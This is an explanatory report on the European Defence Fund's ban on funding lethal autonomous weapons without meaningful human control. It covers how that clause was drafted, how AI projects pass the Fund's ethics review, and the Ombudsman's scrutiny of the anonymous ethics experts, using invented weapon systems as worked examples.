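# Ethics review of AI and autonomy projects in the European Defence Fund, and its scrutiny by the European Parliament

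## What the Fund may not pay for

The European Defence Fund (the Fund) is a European Union programme, running from 2021 to 2027, that pays companies, research institutes and universities in different member states to develop military technology together. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) created it to make Europe's defence industry more competitive and innovative, and to cut the duplication that results when each country develops its own equipment. The Fund pays for research, design, prototypes, testing and certification, but not for producing or buying weapons. Article 10(6) of the regulation also bars funding for certain lethal autonomous weapons, which are, roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 7 requires an ethics review of every proposal, in which the applicants assess their own project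 and the European Commission checks it with the help of outside experts.

The Fund began with a budget of about EUR 8 billion, which Taylor's *EDF 2.0* (2026) divides into EUR 2.7 billion for research and EUR 5.3 billion for development. The European Commission's interim evaluation, *The European Defence Fund* (2025), gives a figure of EUR 7.3 billion by June 2025. The regulation now gives EUR 9.453 billion, with EUR 1.5 billion of that reserved for a wider EU technology scheme. The evaluation does not explain the difference.

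Each year the Commission's department for defence industry and space (DG DEFIS) prepares a work programme that sets the topics. The Commission adopts it and then invites proposals, normally from consortia of at least three organisations from three countries. A committee of member-state representatives votes on the work programme and later on the awards. If the committee delivers no opinion, the Commission cannot go ahead. The European Parliament has no seat on the committee. By Taylor's count, the Fund had supported 224 projects by March 2026.

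### The precursor programmes

Two smaller schemes preceded the Fund. The Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR) ran from 2017 to 2019, and the European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP) covered 2019 and 2020. In September 2020, the Commission confirmed that the EDIDP rules provided for no review of ethical, legal and social aspects (Breton, 2020, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, reference P-004070/2020). It was replying to a written question from a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) about an apparent contradiction in its earlier statements. The answer did not cover PADR. Under EDIDP, a committee of EU officials instead checked that each proposal respected international humanitarian law, the rules of warfare that include the Geneva Conventions. A weapon can pass such a check without anyone asking how much control a soldier will have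 over its attacks.

iMUGS, a project under the precursor programme EDIDP, developed autonomous functions for an existing unmanned ground vehicle. The European Commission reports that the vehicle now clears minefields, evacuates casualties and carries supplies in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces also use autonomous surveillance and threat-recognition tools from another precursor project, AI4DEF. None of these uses involves a machine that fires by itself. However, threat recognition is closely related to targeting, and EDIDP awarded grants without a prior ethics review.

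### How the wording changed

The exclusion began as part of a sentence in a recital of the Commission's 2018 proposal for the Fund. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but create no obligations. This one mentioned products "specifically designed to carry out lethal strikes without any human control" over the decision to engage. A working paper of the Council of the European Union, where the national governments negotiate, preserves the wording. The recital made these products' eligibility "subject to developments in international law", which did not exclude them because no treaty banned them.

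An amendment in the European Parliament's foreign affairs committee, recorded in the database Parltrack (2018), kept the Commission's sentence and added that such products "should be excluded from Union funding". Reinhard Bütikofer, defence spokesperson of the Greens, proposed a much broader ban. His amendment 337, in Parltrack's *26 Amendments of Reinhard BÜTIKOFER related to 2018/0254(COD)*, listed lethal autonomous weapons alongside weapons of mass destruction, cluster munitions, landmines, white phosphorus and depleted uranium. It would have barred funding for any action that contributed to them "in parts or entirely", directly or indirectly, and it counted software, AI features and dual-use technology as contributions. Under that wording, the Fund could not have paid for a target-recognition algorithm that contributed to a banned weapon, but the adopted clause does not mention components.

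In September 2018 Parliament also passed its *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems*. According to the resolution, MEPs were willing to take a similar position on the Fund, and the first version of Parliament's amendment to the Fund's rules matched the resolution's definition. That version, as quoted in *The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), covered weapons that lacked "meaningful human control" over the choice of "individual targets" and over the attack on them. It would therefore have included a weapon with token human control, whereas the Commission's recital described only weapons with none at all.

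The European Parliament's *European Defence Fund 2021–2027* (2018) records that the full Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 12 December 2018 by 337 votes to 178, with 109 abstentions. Much of the argument concerned Article 7, on ethics. According to Agence Europe's *European Defence Fund, European Parliament ready for negotiations with Council*, the Greens and the Socialists and Democrats tried to let the Commission reject already approved actions on ethical grounds. Agence Europe reported that Article 7 was still among the most political points when talks with the Council opened on 16 January 2019. The adopted version requires the Commission to reject proposals that are not ethically acceptable, but contains no rule on stopping an action already under way.

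The two sides reached a deal in February 2019. Greens/EFA's *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry* claimed the exclusion of "killer robots" as the group's one success and called the rest a scandal, because the Fund could still pay for white phosphorus or depleted uranium ammunition without parliamentary scrutiny. The Dutch peace organisation PAX also welcomed the exclusion but worried about other controversial weapons. Of the weapons on Bütikofer's list, only the autonomous ones got their own sentence, and the others are ineligible only where international law already prohibits them.

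The exclusion was narrower than the Greens' announcement made it sound. The agreed wording, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), was weaker than Parliament's first amendment in several ways. The amendment had barred funding for weapons that lacked meaningful human control, but the agreed text barred it only for weapons that lacked even the "possibility" of such control. The new text also replaced "individual targets", which could include a truck or a radar station, with "humans", and it exempted early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. This language barely changed during two more years of negotiation, which were largely about money. Turek notes that all 27 governments voted for the regulation in 2021.

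### What Article 10(6) covers

The first paragraph of Article 10(6) bars funding for anything that international law prohibits using, developing or producing. A future treaty against autonomous weapons could therefore widen the exclusion without any change to the regulation. Recital 10, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* (2021), still makes eligibility subject to developments in international law.

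The second paragraph denies support to projects that develop "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the decisions to select and engage a target "when carrying out strikes against humans". This exclusion applies only to projects that meet all of these conditions.

**Lethal autonomous weapons.** Surveillance tools and decision aids are not weapons, and a system that only jams or disables is arguably not lethal. It is less clear what makes a weapon autonomous. In *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons*, a critical study for the French think tank IRIS, Santopinto (2024) found that neither the Commission nor the Council had adopted a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense defines them as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator.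 Parliament's definition covers only weapons that lack meaningful human control, which makes the exclusion slightly circular because the clause then applies the test of human control a second time.

**The possibility of meaningful human control.** The clause does not define meaningful human control, and the term is not among the 24 defined in Article 2 of the European Union's regulation. Article 2 does define "control", but as decisive influence over a company. Santopinto adds that states have not agreed internationally on when a machine must stop and let a soldier take over.

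His main objection is that a machine can be under human control without a human making the decision to attack. If the law required a human decision before each attack, no manufacturer could use EU money to build a machine able to choose to kill. Because the law requires only human control, a manufacturer can build that machine as long as a supervisor can watch it and step in, even if the supervisor never does. The objection is sound about the word "control" but gives little weight to "meaningful". An operator with two seconds and a blurred image can veto an attack but has hardly any meaningful control, and the Commission could refuse funding on that ground. The text does not settle whether it would, so that depends on the Commission's practice.

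The word "possibility" loosens the test further. Read literally, the test concerns what the weapon allows, not what its users will do with it, so a developer can satisfy it with a feature that armies later leave switched off.

Selection means choosing the target, and engagement means attacking it. The clause names both. On the stricter reading, a person must be able to control both decisions, so a weapon that picks its own targets and needs a person only to press a button would probably be ineligible. On a laxer reading, control over either decision is enough. Santopinto points to a problem that arises on both readings, which is that when software gives detailed and insistent advice on a target, the person who approves the strike may have little independent part in the decision.

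The exclusion covers only strikes against humans, so attacks on drones, missiles and empty equipment fall outside it, however autonomous the weapon. The clause does not specify whether a strike on an object with people inside counts as a strike against humans.

Early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes" are exempt from the ban and remain eligible for funding. Santopinto thinks the legislators probably had air defence in mind, since banning a system that shoots down incoming missiles would be absurd. But the same system can shoot down a crewed aircraft, and Russia has reportedly used the S-300, an air defence missile, against ground targets in Ukraine. The regulation does not define "defensive", so it is unclear whether the exemption covers an automatic gun that guards a military base against intruders. The gun is defensive in one sense, but "countermeasure" more naturally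 suggests a response to an incoming weapon.

### Three invented systems

The systems below are invented, and the verdicts are the author's reading of the text. No EU body has ruled on them.

The Fund can pay for a fully autonomous interceptor that detects an incoming missile, computes its path and fires before anyone could approve the shot, because its target is not human and its purpose is defensive. Two of the Fund's projects, HYDEF and HYDIS2, aim to intercept hypersonic missiles, though the European Commission does not say in its evaluation how much autonomy they involve. If the hypothetical interceptor could also engage crewed aircraft, its eligibility might rest on the defensive exemption alone.

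A loitering munition, a small flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, is a harder case. Suppose that it hunts soldiers and has two settings, one in which an operator confirms each strike and one in which the munition attacks whatever matches its target profile. It is lethal, strikes humans and is not a defensive countermeasure, so its eligibility depends on the meaning of "possibility". On a literal reading, which a consortium's lawyers would probably offer, the project is eligible because the operator setting makes human control possible. The counter-argument is that once someone launches the munition on the automatic setting, nobody can control its choice of victim, so the project has developed exactly the weapon that the exclusion describes. The second reading fits the purpose of the clause better, but the wording favours the first. A careful reviewer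 would at least ask what happens when jamming cuts the link to the operator.

The last system recognises tanks by shape and heat and destroys them, with no operator involved after launch. Because there are people in the tanks, it is unclear whether this counts as a strike against humans. The drafting history suggests it does not, since Parliament's phrase "individual targets" would have covered a tank and the negotiators replaced it with a narrower one. The exemption for defensive countermeasures suggests it does. If the exclusion covered only weapons that target people as such, missile defence would clearly have fallen outside it, and the legislators would have had little reason to add the exemption. This is not decisive, because lawyers also add exemptions out of caution. On balance, the text slightly favours treating the system as eligible, which is an uncomfortable result for a rule that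 its supporters presented as a ban on funding killer robots.

### The clause as a legal precedent

Others give the clause more weight. Turek, a lawyer at the European Parliament who wrote in a personal capacity for the non-profit Article 36, calls the regulation the first legally binding international act to address autonomy in weapons explicitly. Some of the governments that voted for it have opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks. They will find the term harder to dismiss there now that they have accepted it as a workable legal test in the regulation. Turek also argues that the legislators must have thought existing international law insufficient, because they added a separate rule on autonomous weapons to the general bar on prohibited weapons.

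The main limit, according to Turek, is that the exclusion governs the EU budget, not what member states develop with their own money. A government gives up much less by accepting a condition on a grant than by accepting a ban. Turek also acknowledges that the exclusion and its exemptions need closer study, "including around how these formulations have been interpreted and implemented", and recommends inviting the Fund's officials to explain in international discussions how they apply the test. Until they do, the clause is good evidence that 27 governments can agree on the wording, but not that they interpret it the same way.

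### The 2025 amendment and the successor fund

Amendments to the Fund's rules have so far left the exclusion in place. Regulation (EU) 2025/2653 of 19 December 2025, which amended the rules, appears to be the act described in the European Parliament's *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget* (2025), part of the EU's rearmament plan. The consolidated text marks changes to Article 5, which now opens the Fund to Ukraine, Article 6, on disruptive technologies, and Article 8a, on combining and transferring money, but none to Articles 7 and 10. Ukrainian participants therefore come under the same exclusion and ethics review as everyone else.

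Whether the autonomous weapons exclusion will continue from 2028 is undecided. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a European Competitiveness Fund for 2028–2034, which would finance defence research among many other things and repeal the present Fund's 2021 regulation. The proposal's articles on collaborative defence research, eligible recipients, funding rates and award criteria contain no such exclusion (EU Monitor, *Artikelen bij COM(2025)555*). This does not show that the Commission intends to drop it, because such a rule could also appear in a fund's general provisions. The partial negotiating position that the governments agreed on 16 June 2026 also provides for the repeal (Council of the European Union, *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)*, 2026). After a repeal, Article 10(6) of the 2021 regulation would no longer govern new projects, and the exclusion would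 continue only if the new rules included it.

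## How an AI project passes through the ethics review

A proposal to the Fund faces two checks that bear on autonomous weapons. The Commission applies the autonomous weapons exclusion when it decides whether the project is eligible for funding, and it reviews the project's ethics under Article 7. The ethics review covers much besides weapons, including experiments on people and the use of personal data. It is also where applicants explain what their AI does, so in practice the exclusion probably depends on that review.

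This section uses an invented project as an example, and everything that happens to it below is also invented. Four companies propose software that analyses video from a drone, detects vehicles and people, and gives an operator a ranked list of possible targets. The operator decides whether to attack.

### Eligibility, ethics and the law of war

The European Commission's *European Defence Fund Guide for applicants* (2021) sets out the checks for the Fund's first calls. Officials remove inadmissible proposals, such as those that arrive late, and applicants who fall under the EU's general grounds for exclusion. They also check eligibility, ethics, the applicants' capacity to do the work and the quality of the proposal. These checks do not follow a strict sequence. Some eligibility criteria are complicated, so officials may finish checking eligibility only for proposals that have scored well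 enough to win funding or a place on the reserve list.

The exclusion is part of the eligibility check. The Commission rejects any proposal that fails an eligibility criterion, so a proposal for an excluded weapon should not pass this stage, however good its ethics plan.

The ethics review is separate from the weapons review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under that article, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Governments conduct this review themselves, and the result does not decide who gets EU money.

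| Check | Who carries it out | Question | Would it stop an excluded weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility, Article 10(6) | The Commission | May the Fund pay for this? | Yes, this is its purpose |
| Ethics review, Article 7 | The Commission, with independent experts | Is the project ethically acceptable, and on what conditions? | It could, as a second barrier |
| Weapons review, Article 36 | Each state | Would using the weapon break international law? | Only if the weapon also broke existing law, for instance by being indiscriminate |

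Turek describes the regulation as close to a "two-tier" approach, in which some weapons cannot be funded and every other project has to meet legal and ethical duties. The exclusion covers only weapons without the possibility of meaningful human control, while applicants explain in the ethics form how humans will maintain such control. A loitering munition with one supervised and one automatic setting might therefore be eligible on a literal reading of the exclusion but still fail the ethics review.

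### What the applicants declare

The consortium writes an ethics self-assessment as part of its proposal. The self-assessment begins with a table of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as human embryos, personal data, animals and AI. For each yes answer, the consortium describes the issue, explains how it will deal with it and supplies any permits it already holds.

Applicants work from the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), a guide for all EU grant programmes with some questions that apply only to the Fund. Version 2.0, of 13 July 2021, was the first to cover the Fund, and Horizon Europe, the EU's civilian research programme, was still using it in March 2026. The guide is out of date on the EU's AI Act, which it describes as a proposal. The Act has been in force since 2024 and exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. The Commission also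 offers applicants a video tutorial on ethics on its current page about the Fund, *The European Defence Fund in detail*.

The guide lists "target identification and engaging" among the military uses of AI, so the drone project falls under its AI part. Applicants have to show that their system is technically robust and safe, and then base their approach on six principles. The right-hand column below shows how these principles apply to the drone project.

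| Principle | What the Commission expects | In the drone project |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Users make informed decisions and the system does not subordinate them | The operator can question and overrule the ranking |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers protect personal data and collect no more than they need | The companies have a lawful basis for using footage of identifiable people |
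| Transparency | Developers document data and decisions and are open about limitations | The operator knows how often the software errs at night or in fog |
| Fairness, diversity and non-discrimination | Developers avoid bias in data and design | The software does not treat ethnic dress as a sign of a fighter |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers evaluate the effects on people, society and the environment | The companies consider whether police could use the software on crowds |
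| Accountability | Developers and operators take responsibility and can explain results | Records show who approved which target |

The Commission took these principles from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group it had set up wrote for AI in general, and they are hard to apply to weapons. The guide's list of potentially "inherently problematic" AI includes systems that risk causing people physical harm. Read literally, that covers most of what a defence fund pays for. The AI part of the guide has no rule for deciding which harms are acceptable, so reviewers have to decide for themselves, although under the first principle it does repeat the autonomous weapons exclusion.

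More specific questions follow for applicants who use AI in a weapon system. They have to state:

- whether it is possible to establish which functions are automated or autonomous;
- whether the AI could make the weapon indiscriminate, meaning unable to tell lawful targets from civilians;
- whether the design allows an autonomous mode for self-protection and, if so, whether the system can reliably tell threats from everything else.

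For each question, the form calls for a justification of the need and a detailed explanation of "how humans will maintain meaningful control". It also calls for supporting documents, such as an overview of the automated functions and a description of how well the weapon discriminates between targets.

Like the regulation, the AI part of the guide does not define meaningful control. It accepts several kinds of oversight. A person may take part in every decision (human-in-the-loop), supervise the system and step in when necessary (human-on-the-loop), or decide whether, when and how to use it (human-in-command). These differ greatly when the system is a weapon, and the Commission does not specify which kind a lethal strike requires.

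The form is stricter on other subjects. If an applicant declares that a project will destroy human embryos, the form states that the activity is not eligible for funding. No answer about AI weapons leads to that result. The Commission also asks Horizon Europe applicants, but not applicants to the Fund, whether the AI could harm society or the environment, for example through mass surveillance, in its intended use or in "plausible alternative uses". For defence applicants, the general principles and a separate part on misuse still touch on the subject.

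On the form, the drone companies would have to answer yes to using AI and to influencing human decisions. They could answer no to the question about weapon systems, arguing that the drone carries only a camera and the software only gives advice, in which case the three weapon questions would not apply. That would be a poor answer for software that produces a list of targets. Even if they answered no, the question about human decisions would require them to explain how people keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the process.

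### Screening and assessment

Under Article 7(2) of the European Defence Fund regulation, the Commission uses the self-assessment to screen proposals for serious ethical issues. Where appropriate, proposals that raise such issues then undergo a closer ethics assessment. Independent experts, whose names are not published, help the Commission with both steps. The review must be complete before the Commission signs a grant agreement, which it normally does by the end of the year after the call.

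According to a footnote in the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025), the staff document behind the evaluation report, project officers at the Commission pre-screen proposals before the ethics screening, a step the regulation does not mention. A proposal goes on to ethics screening only if it is on the funding list or the reserve list and either the applicants or the project officers have found an ethics issue in it.

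It makes sense not to spend experts' time on proposals that have already lost. The other condition matters more, because a proposal can win a grant without any ethics expert having screened it if the applicants declare no issue and the project officer notices none. The Commission tells applicants that every proposal undergoes an ethics review, which is true only if the pre-screening counts as one. Article 7 perhaps allows that reading, since it requires experts to support the screening but doesn't specify that they see every file. But a reader of the regulation would probably expect experts to be more involved.

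According to the evaluation's table of monitoring data, the Commission had screened 142 proposals by 31 July 2024 and had taken six of them, about 4 per cent, to an ethics assessment. The same table lists 162 projects awarded after the calls of 2021, 2022 and 2023. At least 20 of these projects had therefore not been screened by that date, and more if some of the 142 proposals were on the reserve list. Some of the newest projects may still have been waiting for screening.

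Six assessments is a small number for a fund that develops weapons. Few projects may raise serious issues, the threshold for an assessment may be high, or experts may settle most problems at screening by attaching conditions. The table does not break the six down by subject, so it does not show how many involved AI.

The drone project would be hard to overlook, because recognising targets is its whole purpose. A large project in which autonomy is one work package among many is more likely to be overlooked. The average project has 19 participants from eight countries, and the people who fill in the ethics form may know little about what a partner's engineers are planning.

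The review can end in clearance, conditional clearance or rejection, and the Commission can ask for more information first. Suppose the screening experts send the drone project to assessment. They might ask for error rates for each type of target, how many seconds the operator has, and what the drone does when it loses its radio link. If the companies reply that the operator studies the image and approves every attack, conditional clearance seems reasonable. If they reply that the drone attacks the first target on its list once the link fails, it may be an excluded weapon. The Commission could then find the project ineligible or reject it on ethical grounds.

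### Conditions, monitoring and rejection

Article 7(2) requires the funding agreement to specify the conditions for ethically sensitive work. For the drone project, these might include a log of every recommendation and the operator's response to it, and a report on error rates before field trials. The Commission can also require an outside ethics adviser, which its guide recommends for projects with significant ethical risks. Under the guide, the adviser should be independent of the project and report to both the consortium and the Commission.

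The self-assessment also becomes part of the grant agreement. If the drone companies wrote that an operator approves every attack, that statement can bind them, and the Commission can later verify it through ethics checks, reviews or audits. This encourages applicants to be careful about what they promise, but also to promise little.

Before the relevant work starts, participants must also obtain any approvals that national or local ethics committees and data protection authorities require, under Article 7(3). They keep the documents and give them to the Commission if it asks. The drone companies might need such approval to film volunteers for training data.

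Projects also change. Suppose that jamming ruins the field trials in the second year, and the engineers respond by letting the drone pursue a chosen target without the operator. The companies' original answers are now wrong. The Commission's guide tells participants to get in touch immediately when unexpected ethical issues arise, so the companies should report the change. Article 9 also obliges participants to report changes that may affect eligibility, but it covers which companies may take part, and it is debatable whether the duty extends to the exclusion. If the companies report nothing, the Commission will find out only if it checks.

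By then the Commission can no longer reject the project on ethical grounds under Article 7(4), which covers only proposals. It would have to rely on a breach of the grant agreement instead.

The ethics review's influence weakens further when the project ends. Companies generally own the results of research projects, the EU owns none of the products of development projects, and the regulation leaves arms exports to national governments. An army could later connect the drone software to a munition and remove the approval step. Only one of the three checks, the state's own weapons review, would still apply.

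### The guidance that campaigners obtained

On 28 May 2024, the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT), an alliance of peace groups, asked the Commission for all documents on its ethics reviews of the 101 projects funded from the 2021 and 2022 calls, and on the procedures it had used. The exchange is public under the title *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*.

*The European Defence Fund: The Opaque Use of Public Funds* (2024), Brunet's report for the Centre Delàs, a peace research institute in Barcelona, describes the reply of 24 June. DG DEFIS identified four documents: the guide for applicants, two guidance notes on international humanitarian law from November 2021 and November 2023, and a paper on the Fund's methodology. The guide was already public, and DG DEFIS withheld the other three, saying that disclosure would seriously undermine the Commission's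 decision-making.

ENAAT appealed the next day. It argued that the public had an overriding interest in knowing whether the EU was developing new weapons in line with international law, and it complained of "excessive reliance on self-assessments by the applicants". The Commission decided the appeal on 1 August. According to Brunet, its Secretariat-General accepted ENAAT's arguments and required DG DEFIS to release all three documents.

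Brunet describes the notes as basically a list of treaties and references, without the minimum requirements for a proper ethical assessment. His report draws on work for ENAAT, so this is a critic's description. If it is accurate, the notes would help a reviewer assess weapons that a treaty already bans, such as cluster munitions in most member states, but would help much less with meaningful human control, which no treaty defines.

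The four documents also fell well short of the original request, because all are general and none is a review of a particular project. Such reviews exist. The Commission has told Parliament that it assessed a fighter cockpit project and attached conditions. In its appeal, however, ENAAT did not contest the omission and asked only for the three withheld documents.

In April 2023, the journalist Laure Brillaud asked the Commission for the self-assessments and the experts' assessments of the 60 projects selected from the 2021 call (*request for EDF related documents*). The Commission first asked for her postal address, then closed the request as a duplicate of another she had made, which it promised to answer in due course. The public page for her request shows no substantive answer, and the website lists the response as long overdue.

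### How far the review rests on the applicants' word

Brunet calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise" and doubts that outside evaluators can form a different view of a project when they know only what the applicant declares. He also says the Commission mostly recommends ethics advisers but doesn't guarantee that funded projects have them. He wants independent, non-military experts and civilian ethics committees to examine every AI system in the Fund.

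The Commission gives a different account in a written answer of April 2024, which Brunet reprints. It says it systematically screens proposals, sends them to assessment where appropriate and writes conditions into the grant. It also says it monitors how the cockpit consortium carries out those conditions, including whether its AI complies with the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

An applicant who answers yes to the ethics form's weapon questions has to write explanations and supply documents, and those statements can become binding, so it is unfair to call the form itself "box-ticking". The review also covers the content of the whole proposal, which helps to keep applicants honest. A consortium that wants a high technical score has a strong incentive to describe its autonomous functions in full, and it cannot then easily play them down in the ethics form.

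The criticism is much stronger for applicants who answer "no". Their proposals reach an ethics expert only if a project officer notices what they left out, and the Commission has not published how often that happens. Applicants also write the technical proposal themselves, so a function they leave out of both parts will probably stay hidden until someone tests the system.

Brunet also argues that complying with the Commission's AI guidelines cannot make current deep-learning systems acceptable in weapons, because they are not fully reliable or explainable. This objection would hold even if every applicant were honest. The drone software might rank a farmer's truck as a missile launcher without anyone being able to say why. On paper, the self-assessment guide requires AI systems to be explainable, and developers or operators to be able to explain why a system produces certain outcomes. It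 softens only the duty to explain decisions to users, which applies "whenever possible". If deep learning is as opaque as Brunet claims, a strict reading of the guide would bar most software built on it, so experts have to decide how much explanation is enough. They also have to decide how reliable a system must be, because the AI part of the guide sets no acceptable error rate.

Monitoring is the hardest part of the Commission's account to test. The evaluation's monitoring table counts screenings and assessments but no ethics checks after signature, and the Commission's answer on the cockpit project does not describe what its monitoring has found. Monitoring would be the most important stage for the drone project, because the dangerous function appeared only in the second year.

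## Who the ethics experts are and how they are checked

The outside experts who help the Commission review the ethics of proposals work anonymously. The EU normally publishes the names of the experts it pays to evaluate proposals, but Article 26 of the EU regulation on the Fund makes an exception. The public therefore cannot look up an ethics expert's employer, qualifications or past statements about autonomous weapons. Much of what the public knows about these experts comes from the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions and questioned the Commission about them between 2022 and 2025.

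### What Article 26 requires

The Commission appoints the experts. It recruits them through calls addressed to defence ministries and their agencies, other government bodies, research institutes, universities, business associations and defence companies. It should draw them from as many member states as possible. Each expert's own state must validate their security credentials. In practice, the Commission requires clearance at the level of EU CONFIDENTIAL, the second lowest of the EU's four levels. Once a year, the Commission informs the committee of member-state representatives of the names on its list of experts.

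Experts must have skills, experience and knowledge relevant to their tasks, but the article sets no specific qualification for reviewing ethics. A moral philosopher, a specialist in humanitarian law or a weapons engineer could apply. The article does not mention human rights or humanitarian organisations among the bodies that the Commission should approach.

In its April 2024 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission distinguished ethics experts from evaluation experts, who judge proposals on their merits, and financial experts, who may later confirm certain indirect costs.

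Ethics experts advise the Commission, which makes the decisions. They can advise against clearing a proposal at screening, which may lead to a fuller assessment, and they can recommend conditions for the grant. They cannot award or refuse funding, and they are not responsible for applying the autonomous weapons exclusion.

### The Commission's reasons for secrecy

In December 2022, Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, asked the Commission how it prevented conflicts of interest among experts whom the public could not identify. The European Ombudsman's *Closing note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Commission ensures* summarises the Commission's April 2023 reply, which gave three reasons for withholding the names. The Commission said that third parties could put pressure on the experts, and that publication would expose their specific knowledge of a sensitive industry and undermine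 their security credentials. It also said that people could work out which expert had judged which proposal, because the Fund has few topics and some of them attract few proposals.

The last two reasons are weaker for ethics experts than for evaluation experts. If a specialist in underwater warfare appeared on a published list, companies could guess which topic that person had evaluated. A specialist in the ethics of AI might have reviewed any of dozens of projects, and that expertise is hardly secret. The risk of pressure is similar for both groups. But Article 26 makes the whole list secret, so the Commission cannot publish the ethics experts' names.

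The Commission also argued that member states scrutinise the experts, since national security agencies investigate each one and the committee sees the list. The European Ombudsman noted that the committee's scrutiny appeared to cover only security credentials. A security clearance shows that a state trusts someone with secrets, but it does not show that the person is impartial or knows anything about ethics. The governments are not neutral either, because the Fund pays for the later stages of development, such as prototypes and testing, only if at least two states intend to buy the product or use the technology.

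### From application to contract

An annex to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts* sets out how the Commission selects experts. It covers ethics and evaluation experts but mostly describes the evaluators' work, so some details may differ for ethics panels.

Candidates answer an open call, which runs from August 2021 to December 2027. They register their education, publications and employers on the EU's funding portal and must already hold a security clearance. Before each round of evaluations, the Commission surveys suitable candidates about their expertise and asks whether they expect a conflict of interest with any proposal.

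Staff assess the answers and exclude some people from the start, including members of the Fund's committee, the national contact points who assist applicants, and former Commission staff who left less than three years ago. The Commission also excludes people with too many vested interests, such as representatives of industry groups. People who helped to set a topic may not evaluate proposals for it. A job at a defence company does not in itself disqualify a candidate. The Commission gave the Ombudsman an example of the follow-up questions it sends to experts, in this case for someone whose company was not in the consortium but might have worked on an earlier project on the same subject.

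Project officers then match experts to proposals. They compare the experts' CVs with the list of organisations in each consortium, and may check LinkedIn or ask personal contacts in companies and defence ministries. Each proposal gets at least three experts, or four if it is complex. No two may share a nationality, and none may come from the coordinator's country.

These rules come from DG DEFIS's internal evaluation methodology, apparently the paper it at first withheld from ENAAT. They call for proven expertise in "the technical fields related to the topic". The published summary has no equivalent for ethics, so it is unclear what the Commission looks for in an ethics expert.

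Experts see the proposals only after they have signed a contract that includes a code of conduct. The Commission briefs them on conflicts of interest, and they check the subject of each proposal and the members of its consortium. They then sign a declaration for the proposals assigned to them, stating that they are "not involved in any proposal submitted for evaluation" and hold a valid clearance. They must also confirm in the evaluation software that they have no conflict before they can start writing. A shareholder in an applicant could arguably sign the declaration truthfully, although the code of conduct also covers people who would benefit from the result.

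If an expert reports a possible conflict, a project officer assesses it and records the conclusion in a note. The Commission can keep the expert, remove them from the proposal, remove them from competing proposals as well, or end the contract. It can also audit experts after they have finished.

### What the Ombudsman's inquiry found

O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, concluded from the first exchange that the Commission relied largely on experts' own declarations. On 10 November 2023 she opened an inquiry on her own initiative, OI/5/2023/KR. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts of interest*, she argued that secrecy made robust checks all the more important. Her staff sent written questions and then, in June 2024, obtained 15 confidential documents, which they describe in *Report on the inspection of documents on how the European Commission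 ensures*.

About 300 people had offered to serve by the time the Commission replied. Of these, 52 said in the survey that they had or might have a conflict of interest. This seldom rules a candidate out completely, because the Commission can assign them to other proposals. In the 2021 calls, it removed two evaluation experts from a topic and moved two ethics experts to another call. In the 2022 calls, it removed four evaluation experts and reported no conflicts of interest among ethics experts. It kept no register of the candidates it had turned down earlier in the process.

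The inspectors read nine internal notes on conflicts that experts had declared. In all nine cases, the Commission had taken the expert off at least the proposal in question, which the European Ombudsman considered reasonable. But only two of the notes systematically covered the kinds of conflict in the code of conduct. For the other seven, the Ombudsman could not tell whether staff had skipped a full assessment or had made one without recording it.

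The Commission also supplied three cases, one from the precursor programme EDIDP, in which it had spotted a conflict of interest that the expert had not declared. In each, the expert's employer was among the applicants, which was probably visible from the CV, so these cases are weak evidence that the checks would catch subtler conflicts. Suppose that an ethics expert reviewing the invented drone project has a sister on the board of one of the four companies. O'Reilly found that the Commission had no mechanism for identifying a conflict of that kind unless the expert mentioned it.

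When it replied, the Commission had never audited an expert. The only alerts it had received about conflicts of interest in the 2021 and 2022 calls were the experts' own declarations. O'Reilly called possible audits a useful deterrent, but they are not much of a deterrent if the Commission never carries one out.

O'Reilly closed the case on 9 December 2024. She suggested that the Commission require candidates to submit a signed declaration of interests, and that its staff use a template to assess the conflicts that experts declare. She wanted the declaration to include family and financial interests, as the Commission already required of some other outside advisers, including scientific advisers.

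The inquiry covered only conflicts of interest. O'Reilly did not examine whether the ethics experts' judgements were sound, and she did not review any AI project. Experts with no conflicts could still approve a weapon after a careless reading of "meaningful human control". The evidence about ethics experts' conflicts is also limited, consisting mainly of the two people whom the Commission reallocated in connection with the 2021 calls. The inspectors describe all four notes on those calls as concerning evaluation experts, so they may not have seen a note on either of the two.

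### The changes of 2025

The Commission responded in June 2025 with its *Information from the Commission regarding the suggestions for improvement*, in which it promised to extend the survey. Candidates will have to list relatives who may have links with the defence industry. They will also have to list direct investments in defence companies, such as shares, but not the amounts. DEFEND-S, the software DG DEFIS uses to manage evaluations, will compare these answers with the organisations named in the proposals and flag any match.

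This would catch the sister on the board only if the expert lists her company, so the new check still depends on experts' honesty. The European Commission plans a later version of DEFEND-S that would search company websites and publication databases for undeclared links. The survey also asks only about direct investments and not their amounts, so the Commission would have to ask further to tell a small shareholding from a large one.

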